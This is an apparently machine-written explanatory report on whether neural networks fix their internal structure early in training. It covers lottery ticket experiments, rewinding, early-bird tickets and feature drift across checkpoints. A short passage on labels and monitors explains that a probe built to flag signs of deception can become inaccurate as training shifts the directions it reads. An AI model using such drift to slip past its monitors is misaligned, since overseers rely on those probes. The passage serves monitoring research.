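# Do neural networks fix their internal structure early in training? Lottery tickets, stable features and tracking units across checkpoints

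## What would it mean for a network's structure to be fixed early?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with random weights and adjusts them slightly, thousands or millions of times, until the network can classify images, continue text or perform some other task. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside these networks. Most of this research covers fully trained networks, but a smaller body of work examines when in training their internal structure appears and whether it changes afterwards.

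A common answer is that structure appears almost as soon as training begins and then lasts. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) studied neurons that recur in separately trained language models. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, they write that "networks form persistent representational patterns within the first few training epochs" (an epoch is one pass through the training data). They cite *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* by Frankle and Carbin (2018) and *SVCCA* by Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017). For theoretical support, they cite *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* by Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018).

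These three works study different things, and it is not obvious that together they show that a network has lasting patterns after a few epochs. Frankle and Carbin asked which weights a researcher can delete from a network so that the small remainder still trains well. Raghu and colleagues compared whole layers at different points in training. Saxe and colleagues solved the learning equations of a simplified network and found that it learns the strongest regularities in its data first.

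Engineers also build on the claim. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, describe a method for making a network forget particular training examples. It groups similar training examples using the internal activity of a network trained for only three epochs. They justify this by saying that earlier studies show "representational structure is set within the first few epochs", but acknowledge in an appendix that they did not check this in their own models.

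The strongest recent version of the claim that structure is fixed early comes from *Features have life history. And we should care* (Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues, 2026), which followed two small language models from the Pythia family. It identified about 50 learned features in each model that persist through most of training. It describes this "scaffold" as largely fixed within the first 1% of training, before the models can predict text competently.

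### Weights, neurons and features

A neural network computes in layers. Each neuron in a layer computes a weighted sum of the layer's inputs and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to it (a popular one replaces negative values with zero). The neuron's output is called its activation. The weights are the multipliers in the sum, and they stay the same from one input to the next, while the activations change. Transformers, the design behind current language models, alternate layers of such neurons with attention heads, which move information between positions in a text.

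Neural networks are usually trained by stochastic gradient descent. Each training step runs the network on one example or a small batch, compares its output with the desired one, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that most rapidly reduces the error, called the loss. Image classifiers often train for tens or hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training data. Large language models process most of their text about once, so researchers date events in their training by steps or by tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes. The training program saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals, and most of what researchers know about the course of training comes from comparing checkpoints.

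A feature is a pattern in the input that the network represents, such as the colour blue or a `for` loop in a piece of code. In the simplest case, a single neuron represents the feature. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and nearly inactive otherwise. When a researcher changes this neuron's activation, the model's output shifts towards or away from blue things. Many neurons respond strongly to several concepts that a person would consider unrelated, and researchers call these neurons polysemantic.

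The usual explanation is that a layer has fewer neurons than features to represent. The activations of a layer with 1,000 neurons form a 1,000-dimensional space, which has only one axis per neuron but has room for far more than 1,000 directions that are nearly at right angles to one another. If few features are present at any one time, the network can give each its own direction, spread over many neurons, with only a little interference between features. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Raghu and colleagues saw signs of this spreading in an image classifier, where 100 neurons, chosen for their importance to the 20 most useful directions in a layer, gave lower accuracy than the 20 directions themselves. Interpretability researchers therefore now tend to treat a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, and to follow learned features as well as neurons and heads. In this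 report, "unit" means whichever of these a study follows.

### Five things that could persist

A network's behaviour is how it maps inputs to outputs. A researcher can test whether that behaviour has settled by comparing the loss or accuracy at two checkpoints. Comparing the predictions on each input is a stricter test, since two checkpoints can have the same score but make different mistakes.

The weights may also settle, or some coarser property of them may, such as the pruning mask. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, one for each weight, that records which weights a researcher keeps when pruning the network. If the same mask worked at every stage of training, the same connections would suffice throughout, but their values could still change a great deal. The lottery ticket experiments concern masks and starting weights.

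Raghu and colleagues record a neuron's activation on each of *m* inputs, which gives a vector in *m*-dimensional space. The subspace that a layer spans is the set of all vectors that weighted sums of its neurons' vectors can produce. A linear readout is one such weighted sum, so if the subspace persists, everything that a linear readout could extract from the layer remains available, even if the individual neurons' vectors change.

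A learned feature's firing pattern and its direction can settle at different times. The firing pattern is the list of the feature's activations over a fixed set of inputs, so it describes what the feature responds to. The direction is where the feature lies in the layer's activations, which determines how later parts of the network can read it. Stecher and colleagues extracted features with small auxiliary networks called sparse autoencoders and compared both properties with their final state. For the lasting features, the firing patterns already correlated highly with the final ones after 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, but the directions were still close to random and kept changing through most of the run.

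Fixed structure could also mean that the same units keep carrying a representation. Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, recorded, for each of 169 elements of Python, the 5% of neurons that responded most strongly to it in OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code. For the 16 elements whose grammar dictates a particular next token, the loss on those tokens reached its floor within the first 4% of training. A linear readout could identify the elements almost perfectly at each of three trained checkpoints. Yet only 14% of the neurons in the sets at the 4% mark were still in the sets at the end of training. The term "representational drift" comes from neuroscience, where researchers have watched the neurons behind a skill change over days and weeks while the animal behaved as before.

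If all the weights stayed exactly the same, so would everything else. None of the other items here guarantees this. The network's behaviour can stay the same while its weights change, a mask can stay the same while the weights it keeps change in value, and a feature can keep responding to the same inputs while its direction changes. Evidence that one of these settled early is therefore weak evidence about the rest, and a claim about one has to cite evidence about that same one.

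### Two neurons

The smallest case has a layer with two neurons. At an early checkpoint their activations are a₁ and a₂, which are uncorrelated over the inputs and have equal variance. Suppose a₁ is high on French text and a₂ is high on quoted speech. At a later checkpoint the layer holds

b₁ = (a₁ + a₂)/√2 and b₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/√2.

No information is lost, because the old activations can be recovered from the new ones: a₁ = (b₁ + b₂)/√2 and a₂ = (b₁ − b₂)/√2. The two neurons span the same subspace as before. The next layer can still compute u₁a₁ + u₂a₂ by changing its weights to (u₁ + u₂)/√2 on the first neuron and (u₁ − u₂)/√2 on the second, so the network's behaviour need not change.

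The neurons have changed, though. If v is the common variance, the covariance of a₁ with b₁ is v/√2. Since b₁ also has variance v, the correlation between the first neuron's old and new activations is 1/√2, about 0.71. For the second neuron it is −0.71. Squaring gives one half, so half of each new neuron's variance comes from French and half from quotation. Both neurons had clean labels and are now polysemantic, but the layer as a whole carries the same information as before.

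A swap, where b₁ = a₂ and b₂ = a₁, looks similar but is much less serious. Comparing neurons by their position in the layer gives a correlation of 0, which is worse than the rotation's 0.71. But a researcher who correlates every old neuron with every new one and chooses the best pairing recovers both neurons with a correlation of 1. This matching doesn't help with the rotation, because either pairing gives correlations of magnitude 0.71.

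| Change between checkpoints | Correlation by position | Correlation after best matching | Subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | same |
| Swap | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same |
| Rotation | 0.71, −0.71 | 0.71 in size | same |

A method that compares only subspaces gives all three rows a perfect score. Raghu and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't favor representations that line up with individual neurons. This helps when comparing layers but limits the method's use for tracking a neuron.

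How freely a real network's activations can rotate depends on its design. In the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the solution fixes the hidden layer only "up to an arbitrary rotation", so it doesn't determine what any single neuron does. Ordinary networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating the activations before this step generally changes what the layer computes, and the next layer cannot always compensate. In either kind of network, swapping two neurons along with their incoming and outgoing weights leaves the computation unchanged. The example shows what a stable subspace permits, but how often training produces such a change has to be measured.

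### What a label or a monitor needs

People rely on labels and tools that depend on a network's internal structure, and they expect these to keep working. A researcher may label a neuron "French text", or build a probe, which is a small classifier that reads a concept from a layer's activations. A monitor may run such a probe continuously to flag, for instance, signs of deception. If training continues afterwards, the usefulness of the label or probe depends on which parts of that structure persisted.

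In the two-neuron case, the label "French text" describes only half of what the first neuron responds to after the rotation. A probe that read French from that neuron, with unchanged weights, now also responds to quotation marks and will give false positives on quoted English. A probe refitted to the new checkpoint works perfectly. A label stays accurate only if its unit keeps the same firing pattern, and an old probe only if the direction it reads stays the same. Refitting works as long as the subspace is preserved, but it requires labelled examples and someone who knows when to refit.

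Published findings about model internals face the same risk. *Position* (2026), a paper urging researchers to study training dynamics, notes that researchers who identify a circuit (a group of components that together perform a task) in the language model GPT-2 Small typically don't know whether it exists at intermediate training steps. A unit can also survive to the end of training without doing much for the finished network. The paper gives the example of neurons that respond to a single output class, which looked promising for interpretation until later work showed they were a remnant of early training.

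### How early is "early"?

"Within the first few epochs" means little without the length of the run. Five epochs are 1% of a 500-epoch run, but more than the whole of training for a language model that reads its data once. *Layer by Layer* (2025) is even less precise when it reports that the layers of Pythia nearest the input change very little after "the initial phase of training", since that phrase by itself doesn't specify when the phase ends.

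Where studies do estimate how long the early phase lasts, their estimates vary widely. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected several in *Enlightenment Period Improving DNN Performance*. For image classifiers trained on the CIFAR collections of small pictures, the estimates were 10–20, 40–60 and 25–100 epochs, depending on what each study measured. For language models, one estimate was 30–50% of training. Their own estimate is up to the first 4% of training, when weights fluctuate most and noise in the data does the most harm.

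| Source | What was in place or under way | Point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Wilam | Distinct sets of neurons for Python elements, at the first checkpoint | 0.2% (1,000 steps) |
| Stecher and colleagues | 59–73% of the eventual lasting features | 0.7% (1,000 steps) |
| Liu and colleagues | Strong fluctuation of the weights | up to 4% (20 of 500 epochs) |
| Nandan and colleagues | Neurons shared across models, at the first checkpoint | 25% (100,000 steps) |

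A study cannot determine exactly when a structure formed if it was already present at the first checkpoint. Nandan and colleagues describe their shared neurons as emerging early, but their analysis has no checkpoints before 25% of training, so they cannot distinguish a neuron that formed in the first 1% from one that formed at 20%. Wilam's first checkpoint came a hundred times earlier as a share of training, but the neuron sets had already formed by then, so that study missed their formation too.

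Percentages can mislead too, because they depend on how long the run lasted. A span of 1,000 steps is 0.7% of the Pythia run and 0.2% of the OpenCoder run. If either run had been twice as long, the same event would have come at half the percentage, even if the network had learned it in the same way. A usable claim about early structure includes the step or token count as well as the percentage, and specifies what stopped changing.

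## What did the lottery ticket experiments find?

Pruning a network means deleting some of its weights, in practice by fixing them at zero. Engineers prune trained networks so that they take less computation to run, and they can often remove more than 90% of the weights without losing accuracy. But pruned networks trained from scratch had usually learned more slowly and ended up less accurate than the originals. Frankle and Carbin looked for small networks that train well from the start.

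### The hypothesis and the conjecture

Take a network with random starting weights θ₀. Suppose it reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples after j training steps, with test accuracy a. Multiplying θ₀ entry by entry by a pruning mask m, written m ⊙ θ₀, leaves the kept weights at their starting values and sets the others to zero. Now train this smaller network on the same data, with the mask held fixed, and suppose it reaches its lowest held-out loss after j′ steps with accuracy a′. The lottery ticket hypothesis of Frankle and Carbin is that some mask exists for which

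j′ ≤ j, a′ ≥ a, and m keeps only a small fraction of the weights.

They call such a subnetwork a winning ticket, because its connections happened to draw starting weights that make it easy to train.

The hypothesis is only that a suitable subnetwork exists. It allows any method of finding the mask, and in the experiments the mask comes from the end of a complete training run. In the same paper, Frankle and Carbin make a stronger conjecture, that gradient descent selects and trains a well-initialized subset of the weights. If so, large networks would be easier to train because they contain more subnetworks and are therefore more likely to contain a well-initialized one. They call this conjecture "untested".

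Only the conjecture describes what happens inside the full network during training. A subnetwork can train well on its own even if the full network doesn't rely on it.

### How iterative magnitude pruning works

Frankle and Carbin found their tickets with a procedure now known as iterative magnitude pruning, or IMP:

1. Give the network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network to the end.
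3. Delete the 20% of the surviving weights that have the smallest absolute values, and record the deletions in the mask.
4. Set the surviving weights back to their saved values.
5. Return to step 2 with the smaller network, and stop when it is small enough.

Each round keeps 80% of the weights left by the previous round, so 0.8ⁿ of the original weights remain after n rounds. That is 64% after two rounds, 16.8% after eight and 3.5% after fifteen. Every round requires a full training run. A one-shot version, which trains once and then makes all the deletions at once, also finds winning tickets, but the iterative version finds smaller ones.

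Suppose five weights start at 0.30, −0.10, 0.20, 0.05 and −0.40, and end training at 0.90, −0.60, 0.10, 0.70 and −0.50. The first round deletes the third weight because it is the smallest at the end of training, even though it started out larger than two of the others. The next run starts from 0.30, −0.10, 0, 0.05 and −0.40. The weights in a ticket are therefore selected by their size at the end of training but reset to their values from the start. Frankle and Carbin also tried selecting weights by their size before any training. On their smallest network, this did worse than an IMP mask with freshly drawn starting weights.

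### The controls and the first results

An IMP subnetwork may train well because of its mask, its starting weights or the combination. It may also train well simply because the original network was so oversized that any subnetwork of that size would. Two controls help separate these explanations. Random reinitialization keeps the IMP mask but draws new starting weights from the same distribution. Random pruning keeps the same number of weights but chooses them at random.

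The smallest test case was LeNet, a network with 266,000 weights that classifies MNIST's images of handwritten digits. With 21% of the weights left, the winning tickets reached their lowest held-out loss 38% sooner than the full network. With 13.5% left, their accuracy was more than 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's, and it didn't fall back to the full network's level until only 3.6% were left. Reinitialized networks with the same masks learned more slowly with each round of pruning and started losing accuracy when about 21% of the weights were left.

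Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues later repeated the comparison with 3.5% of LeNet's weights in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020). The full network reached 98.3% accuracy and the IMP subnetwork 98.2%. Reinitializing the subnetwork gave 97.5%, and random pruning gave 96.7%. On this task, the IMP mask alone improved accuracy by 0.8 points over a random mask, and the original starting weights added another 0.7.

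Frankle and Carbin also tested three small convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters across an image, on CIFAR-10, a set of images in ten classes. The best tickets reached their lowest held-out loss 2.5 to 3.5 times faster than the full networks. The largest gain in test accuracy was 3.3 to 3.5 points, depending on the network. All three networks stayed above their original accuracy until about 2% of the weights remained.

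In these convolutional networks, however, reinitialized tickets did no better than randomly pruned networks, so the mask had no measurable value without its original starting weights. Frankle and Carbin suggest that LeNet differs because its inputs are individual pixels, so a mask can help just by dropping those at the edge of a digit image, which carry little information.

### Where the original recipe failed

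Winning tickets were harder to find in deeper networks, even in the first experiments. Frankle and Carbin found none in VGG-19, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 20 million weights, at the usual learning rate of 0.1 (the learning rate scales each weight update). They found them after adding warmup, which gradually raises the learning rate from zero at the start of training.

In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) compared original starting weights with fresh ones at two learning rates, using one-shot pruning on CIFAR-10. At a rate of 0.1, with 20% of the weights left in VGG-16, the original starting weights gave 93.74% accuracy and fresh ones gave 93.72%. At 0.01, the original weights led by 92.75% to 92.07%, but were still less accurate than fresh weights at the higher rate. When they pruned whole filters instead of single weights, the original starting weights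 gave no advantage at either rate.

Frankle and Carbin agreed that reinitialized networks perform well after moderate pruning, and confirmed this for VGG-19 with 20% of its weights remaining. But their claim was about much smaller networks. With learning rate warmup, they found winning tickets in VGG-19 with as little as 1.5% of the weights, and reinitializing these small networks greatly reduced their accuracy.

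Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019), in *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, could not reproduce the lottery ticket result on two harder tasks. They removed between 50% and 98% of the weights from ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier for the large photograph collection ImageNet, and from a Transformer that translates text. Their test differed slightly from the original because their benchmark was a network pruned gradually during training, not the full network. They thought the harder tasks and larger models probably explained the failure.

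The 2020 paper by Frankle and colleagues put numbers on the problem. With weights reset to step 0 and standard training settings, the IMP subnetwork fell short of the full network by 3.2 points for ResNet-20 (a small relative of ResNet-50), 2.8 for VGG-16 and 2.4 for ResNet-50. On ResNet-50 the subnetwork's 73.7% was hardly better than the 73.4% from reinitialization or the 73.1% from random pruning. A lower learning rate or warmup removed the shortfall on CIFAR-10:

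| Network and learning rate | Weights kept | Accuracy of full network | Shortfall of IMP subnetwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, standard (0.1) | 16.8% | 91.7% | 3.2 points |
| ResNet-20, low (0.01) | 8.6% | 88.8% | −0.2 |
| ResNet-20, warmup to 0.03 | 8.6% | 89.7% | 0.1 |
| VGG-16, standard (0.1) | 1.5% | 93.7% | 2.8 points |
| VGG-16, low (0.01) | 5.5% | 91.7% | 0.1 |
| VGG-16, warmup to 0.1 | 1.5% | 93.4% | 0.2 |

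Lowering ResNet-20's learning rate narrows the gap by 3.4 points, but 2.9 of those come from the full network getting worse. Warmup on VGG-16 is a better fix, since it narrows the gap by 2.6 points while the full network loses only 0.3.

### Rewinding

Warmup makes the first updates smaller, so its success suggested that pruned networks have trouble with the earliest part of training. In *Stabilizing the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) therefore changed only how IMP resets the surviving weights. They rewound these weights to the values the full network had reached at step k, instead of their random starting values, and trained the subnetwork from there.

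The hypothesis was revised to fit the results. Suppose the full network reaches accuracy a* in T* steps, and call its weights at step k W_k. The revised hypothesis is that, for some k much smaller than T*, there is a mask m that keeps few weights, such that training from m ⊙ W_k reaches accuracy of at least a* in no more than T* − k further steps. With k = 0, this is close to the original hypothesis.

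Rewinding worked on ImageNet without any change to the learning rate. A ResNet-50 subnetwork with 30% of the weights matched the full network when rewound to 4.4% of the way into training. Inception-v3, another large image classifier, gave the same result when rewound to 3.5%.

*The Early Phase of Neural Network Training* (Frankle, Schwab and Morcos, 2020) reports the timing for ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. Subnetworks with 16.8% of the weights matched the full network when rewound to step 500 or later, and rewinding to points beyond about step 2,000 gave essentially no further gain. These points are 0.8% and 3.2% of the way through the 63,000-step runs in the 2020 comparison.

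The network learns a lot in its first 500 steps. ResNet-20 classified 55% of the test images correctly at step 400, the end of the first epoch, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. By step 2,000 it was close to 80%.

Rewinding to a later step changes what the experiment is evidence for. The original hypothesis was about lucky initial weights, drawn at random before any training. A subnetwork rewound to step 500 starts from weights that training has already shaped, and the weights that IMP later deletes took part in that training. Frankle and colleagues therefore call subnetworks with k > 0 "matching" instead of "winning tickets". They also found that subnetworks tend to match the full network's accuracy when rewound to about the point where the random order of the training examples stops affecting which solution they reach, or later.

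For larger image classifiers, the evidence therefore supports a claim about early training, not initialization. The claim is still only that the subnetwork would suffice if trained from that early point. IMP derives the mask from the fully trained network and then applies it to the weights from step 500, so the result doesn't show that anyone could have identified the mask at step 500, or that the full network had settled on those connections by then.

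The interpretation of such results also depends on how much of the network was pruned. In ResNet-20, randomly pruned networks match the full one when more than 80% of the weights remain, so we learn little about IMP from a match in that range. Between 80% and 13.4%, only IMP subnetworks match. Below 13.4%, neither kind of subnetwork matched at any rewinding step that Frankle and colleagues tried. For VGG-16, the corresponding limits are 16.8% and 1.2%.

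### Masks that stop changing early

A more direct test of whether the mask settles early is to compute one after every epoch and compare the masks. *Drawing Early-Bird Tickets* (You, Li and colleagues, 2019) did this for two image classifiers, VGG16 and PreResNet101, trained for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes).

Their masks cover channels, the outputs of whole filters, rather than single weights. The network multiplies each channel by a scaling factor learned along with its weights. After each epoch, You and colleagues made a mask that marked the channels with the smallest factors as pruned. They measured the distance between two masks as the Hamming distance, the number of entries in which they differ, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Once the last five distances between masks from consecutive epochs were all below 0.1, they stopped training, pruned the network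 and trained what was left. They call the result an early-bird ticket.

For VGG16 on CIFAR-100 with 20% of the channels pruned, the masks changed quickly at first, only slowly after about epoch 10, and hardly at all after about epoch 80. With half the channels pruned instead, a mask from epoch 10 led to a final accuracy of 71.1%, compared with 69.7% for one from the end of training.

This comes closer than IMP to showing that something in the network settles early. However, the training schedule cuts the learning rate to a tenth at epoch 80, so the near-standstill from that point could be due to smaller updates.

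The 0.1 threshold is also fairly loose. If 20 of 100 channels are pruned and the distance is a share of all channels, a distance of 0.1 means that five pruned channels have come back and five others have been pruned in their place. About a quarter of the pruned set could therefore change in every epoch without breaking the rule. Comparing all pairs of epochs gives better evidence, since it would reveal slow changes that add up.

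The weights of early-bird tickets are also not rewound after pruning, so the 1.4-point advantage of the epoch-10 ticket may come from its weights as much as from its mask. The learning rate has the opposite effect from the one in the original lottery ticket experiments. When You and colleagues searched for masks at a rate of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the epoch-10 ticket reached only 66.7%, even though they retrained the tickets from both searches in the same way.

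On ImageNet, the method could prune fewer channels without losing accuracy. An early-bird ResNet18 with 10% of its channels pruned reached 69.8% accuracy, slightly above the full network's 69.6%, but with 30% pruned, accuracy dropped to 68.3%.

### Ticket searches in 2025 and 2026

Rewinding is still the standard that researchers try to beat with newer methods. Arora and Teuscher (2025), in *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, describe rewinding as the state of the art for accuracy at a given size and aim to get similar results with much less computation.

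Their method trains the network briefly, freezes its weights and then searches for the mask directly. Each weight gets a probability of being kept, and gradient descent adjusts these probabilities so that the masked network's outputs stay close to the unmasked network's. A second term in the objective holds the number of kept weights near a target. At the end, the search keeps the weights with the highest probabilities.

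With 1.44% of ResNet-20's weights left, IMP with rewinding reached 80.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after nineteen rounds and 3,058 epochs of computation. Concrete Ticket Search reached 80.3% in 320 epochs. Both used weights from step 3,000, or epoch 7.5. Older methods that score each weight separately before training reached only 62.6% to 70.2%. Arora and Teuscher point out that shuffling these older methods' masks within each layer makes no difference, so the methods seem to identify how many weights each layer needs but not which ones.

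The new search suggests that weights from epoch 7.5 already contain enough information to pick a good mask, without IMP's repeated runs to the end of training. This goes further than rewinding. The resulting mask works about as well as IMP's but isn't necessarily the same one. At this size, neither method's subnetworks get near the full network's accuracy of roughly 92%, so they aren't winning tickets by the original definition.

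Other research does go back to initialization. A "strong" lottery ticket is a subnetwork that performs well with its random initial weights unchanged, so the only training is choosing the mask. Tsayag and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Uncovering a Winning Lottery Ticket with Continuously Relaxed Bernoulli Gates*, attach an adjustable gate to every weight and train only the gates. They reached 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 8.5% of a ResNet50's weights. They also tested vision transformers, which apply the transformer design to images. One of these, Swin-T, reached 80% accuracy with half its weights, compared with 87.3% for a fully trained version.

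Strong tickets show that a large random network contains many usable subnetworks, but not that ordinary training settles on one of them early, because the gates learn from the training data for 30 to 100 epochs while the weights stay fixed. There is some evidence that good masks use patterns already present in the starting weights. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) found that, in small artificial networks, one kind of ticket starts with many of its final feature patterns complete or nearly complete.

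### What is known about transformers and language models

There is less evidence for text models. Gale and colleagues failed with a translation Transformer, but *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (Brix, Bahar and Ney, 2020) reports more success with a version of the method that allows a few training steps before pruning. On English–German and English–French translation, the subnetworks performed about as well as networks produced by ordinary magnitude pruning, with up to 85% of the weights removed.

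Researchers have also applied early-bird tickets to other kinds of network. *Early-Bird Diffusion* (2025) uses them in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. *Early Transformers* (2024) measured mask distances throughout the training of vision transformers, but measured them in language models only during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is the short additional training that adapts a model to a task after pretraining, the long first run on general text. The language model measurements therefore miss pretraining, which is the period that matters for claims about when a language model's structure forms.

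None of these experiments tracked a pruning mask through the pretraining of a large language model. Doing so with IMP would take a lot of compute, because pruning a network to 16.8% of its weights requires eight complete training runs, and testing the result requires a ninth. Concrete Ticket Search would need considerably less compute, but Arora and Teuscher tested it on image classifiers.

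## Do winning tickets show that features are fixed early?

The lottery ticket experiments are about accuracy, so it takes an argument to get from them to a claim about lasting features. The most natural one goes like this:

1. A subnetwork rewound to an early step trains to the full network's accuracy.
2. So the network at that step already holds what the final network needs.
3. So its representations are already fixed.

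The starting premise holds for image classifiers that have had some training and are not pruned too far, but neither conclusion follows directly from it. The mask comes from fully trained networks, so some of the information in the subnetwork may come from the end of training. A network can also be capable of learning a representation without already having it. For example, a full network with random weights also trains to full accuracy, but this doesn't show that its features are fixed at initialization.

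Frankle and Carbin's experiments, and those that introduced rewinding, measured only accuracy and learning speed. They did not follow features from one checkpoint to another. Later researchers came closer to testing whether features are fixed early by changing one part of a ticket at a time and checking whether the ticket still trained well.

### Signs and masks in small networks

Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, used the same kinds of small network as the original experiments. They kept the IMP masks but replaced the starting weights in three ways: with new random values, with the old values shuffled within each layer, and with positive or negative constants of the same size throughout each layer. None of these worked as well as the original weights. All three improved when each new weight had the same sign as the weight it replaced. The constants then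 did about as well as the original values, which suggests that winning tickets in these networks don't depend on the exact sizes of their starting weights.

The mask itself holds a lot of information. Zhou and colleagues trained networks to find which weights became large without changing sign. They then went back to the untrained networks, kept only those weights, and replaced each with a constant of the same sign. Without further training, the resulting networks reached up to 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%.

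"Deconstructing Lottery Tickets" argues that "masking is training". IMP tends to delete weights that were shrinking towards zero, so setting them to zero continues what training was already doing. The paper tests this by freezing some pruned weights at their starting values instead of at zero. Freezing all of them this way generally gave worse networks, but freezing only those that had grown during training, and setting the rest to zero, worked as well as ordinary pruning or better. Applying a mask to early weights therefore moves them towards the trained network, which makes the early state look more finished than it was.

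### What deeper networks need from the first 500 steps

The signs of the weights were not enough in deeper networks. In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle and colleagues took ResNet-20 subnetworks that train well from step 500 and altered their weights at that point. They also tried replacing the first 500 steps (1.25 epochs) with other kinds of training. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of a layer's random starting weights.

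| Starting state of the subnetwork | Result after training |
|---|---|
| Signs from step 500, sizes from initialization | no better than rewinding to step 0 |
| Sizes from step 500, signs from initialization | clearly better than step 0, worse than step 500 |
| Step 500 weights shuffled within each layer | no better than step 0 |
| Step 500 weights plus random noise | some benefit survives up to 0.5–1σ |
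| 40 epochs of predicting how far an image has been rotated | trains well |
| 40 epochs on blurred images with correct labels | similar to step 500 |
| Up to 10 epochs on random labels | no better than step 0 |

The shuffling result is the best evidence here that something specific has formed by step 500. Shuffling a layer keeps the same weights but puts them in different places, and the benefit of early training disappears. So the benefit depends on how the weights are arranged, not just on their distribution. We would expect this if the network had begun to build feature detectors, although Frankle and colleagues didn't look for any.

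The results from adding noise are more mixed. A network that tolerates noise half as large as its original random weights (0.5σ) doesn't depend on exact weight values. By step 2,000, subnetworks withstood noise of 1σ and kept some benefit at 2σ. Larger disturbances tended to go with lower final accuracy, with a correlation of −0.67 at step 500, so part of the damage from shuffling may come simply from how far it moves the weights.

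The rotation experiment shows that what a ticket needs from early training doesn't have to be specific to the final classes. The network learned to identify whether images had been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, without labels such as "cat" or "truck". After 40 epochs, 32 times the usual length of this phase, it was a good starting point for finding and training subnetworks on the real task. Training on the correct labels produces such a starting point faster, and training on false labels doesn't produce one.

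Predicting rotations and classifying blurred photographs are different tasks, but both prepared the network well enough, so it is also hard to argue that a ticket depends on one fixed set of early features. The two tasks might produce the same general-purpose features, such as edge detectors, but confirming that would require comparing the features directly.

### A second look at signs

*Find A Winning Sign* (Oh, Baik and Lee, 2025) argues that preserving signs failed in deeper networks because of the normalization layers, which rescale and shift activations. The scaling parameters start at 1 and nearly always stay positive, so their signs carry almost no information.

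One study pruned networks with a variant of iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) that restarts the learning-rate schedule each round but never resets the weights. Copying the final mask and weight signs to a randomly initialized network worked no better than copying the mask alone. When the study also copied the trained normalization parameters, the network trained about as well as the original pruned one.

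They then changed the pruning runs so that the network had to work with random mixtures of trained and initial normalization parameters. After this, the mask and signs were enough. With the mask and signs from these runs, a randomly initialized ResNet-50 with 27% of its weights reached 74.65% on ImageNet, compared with 75.26% for the full network. With a mask and signs from the unmodified runs, it reached 73.20%.

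This result restores the importance of signs in deeper networks, but it uses signs from the end of training, whereas Frankle and colleagues took theirs from steps 500 and 2,000. *Sign-In to the Lottery* (2025) reports that networks that start out full and are then made sparse learn the right signs early. This is among the findings in this section that come closest to showing that features are fixed early. However, sign is a coarse property of individual weights, and a neuron that adds up hundreds of inputs can change a great deal while all their signs stay the same. Frankle and colleagues also concluded that the sign changes in ResNet-20 between steps 500 and 2,000 were important, even though only 9% of signs changed.

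### What a mask encodes

A network can be described as a point in a space with one axis for each weight. If there are three weights and the mask is (1, 0, 1), the pruned network must lie on the plane where the second weight is zero. A real mask confines the network to a similar "axial subspace" with many more dimensions. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) asked in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* why training from early weights within this subspace leads to a good solution.

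Their answer relies on linear mode connectivity, meaning that the error stays flat along the straight line between two trained networks' weights. Each pruning round's solution lies in a region of equally good networks connected to it in this way. At high levels of pruning, iterative magnitude pruning (IMP) kept the full network's accuracy only when the next mask's subspace crossed this region and training ended inside it. In ResNet-20, this happened when the weights were rewound to their values at step 2,000, but not at step 250 or step 0.

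To study how training finds the region again from such an early point, Paul and colleagues shifted the weights at the rewinding step in a random direction, by the same distance as the next round of pruning would. Training still led to the connected region. By that step, small changes to the weights no longer affect which region training reaches.

This supports a more careful version of the argument's middle step. By step 2,000, training reliably returns to the same region of good solutions, given a mask from the end of training. However, the region is defined by error, and two networks with the same error can use different features. The region can also shift over many rounds. On ImageNet, each successful solution was connected to the next, but an error barrier separated the first from the last.

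*Sifting out the features by pruning* (Pellegrini and Biroli, 2021) shows more concretely how training shapes a mask. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, but the connections that survive IMP in such a network are local. They form patterns like those that engineers build into convolutional networks by hand.

Khan, Oikarinen and Weng (2023), in *Concept-Monitor*, pruned a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 in rounds, resetting the surviving weights to their step-0 values after each round. They used an automatic labelling method to count neurons that respond to a recognizable concept. The share of such neurons rose from round to round, even though every surviving weight had its original random value. Many of the new concepts were simple ones, such as colours.

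Deleting weights had created these features, so a feature found in a rewound ticket may not have been in the full network at the same step. These tickets were also less accurate than the full network, at 91.2% after eight rounds compared with 94.3% before pruning.

### Moving a mask to another network

A mask specifies which connections between particular neurons to keep, but the order of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. If neuron 5 in one network does the job of neuron 12 in another, a mask copied from the first network will keep the wrong connections in the second. This might explain why masks work poorly with new starting weights.

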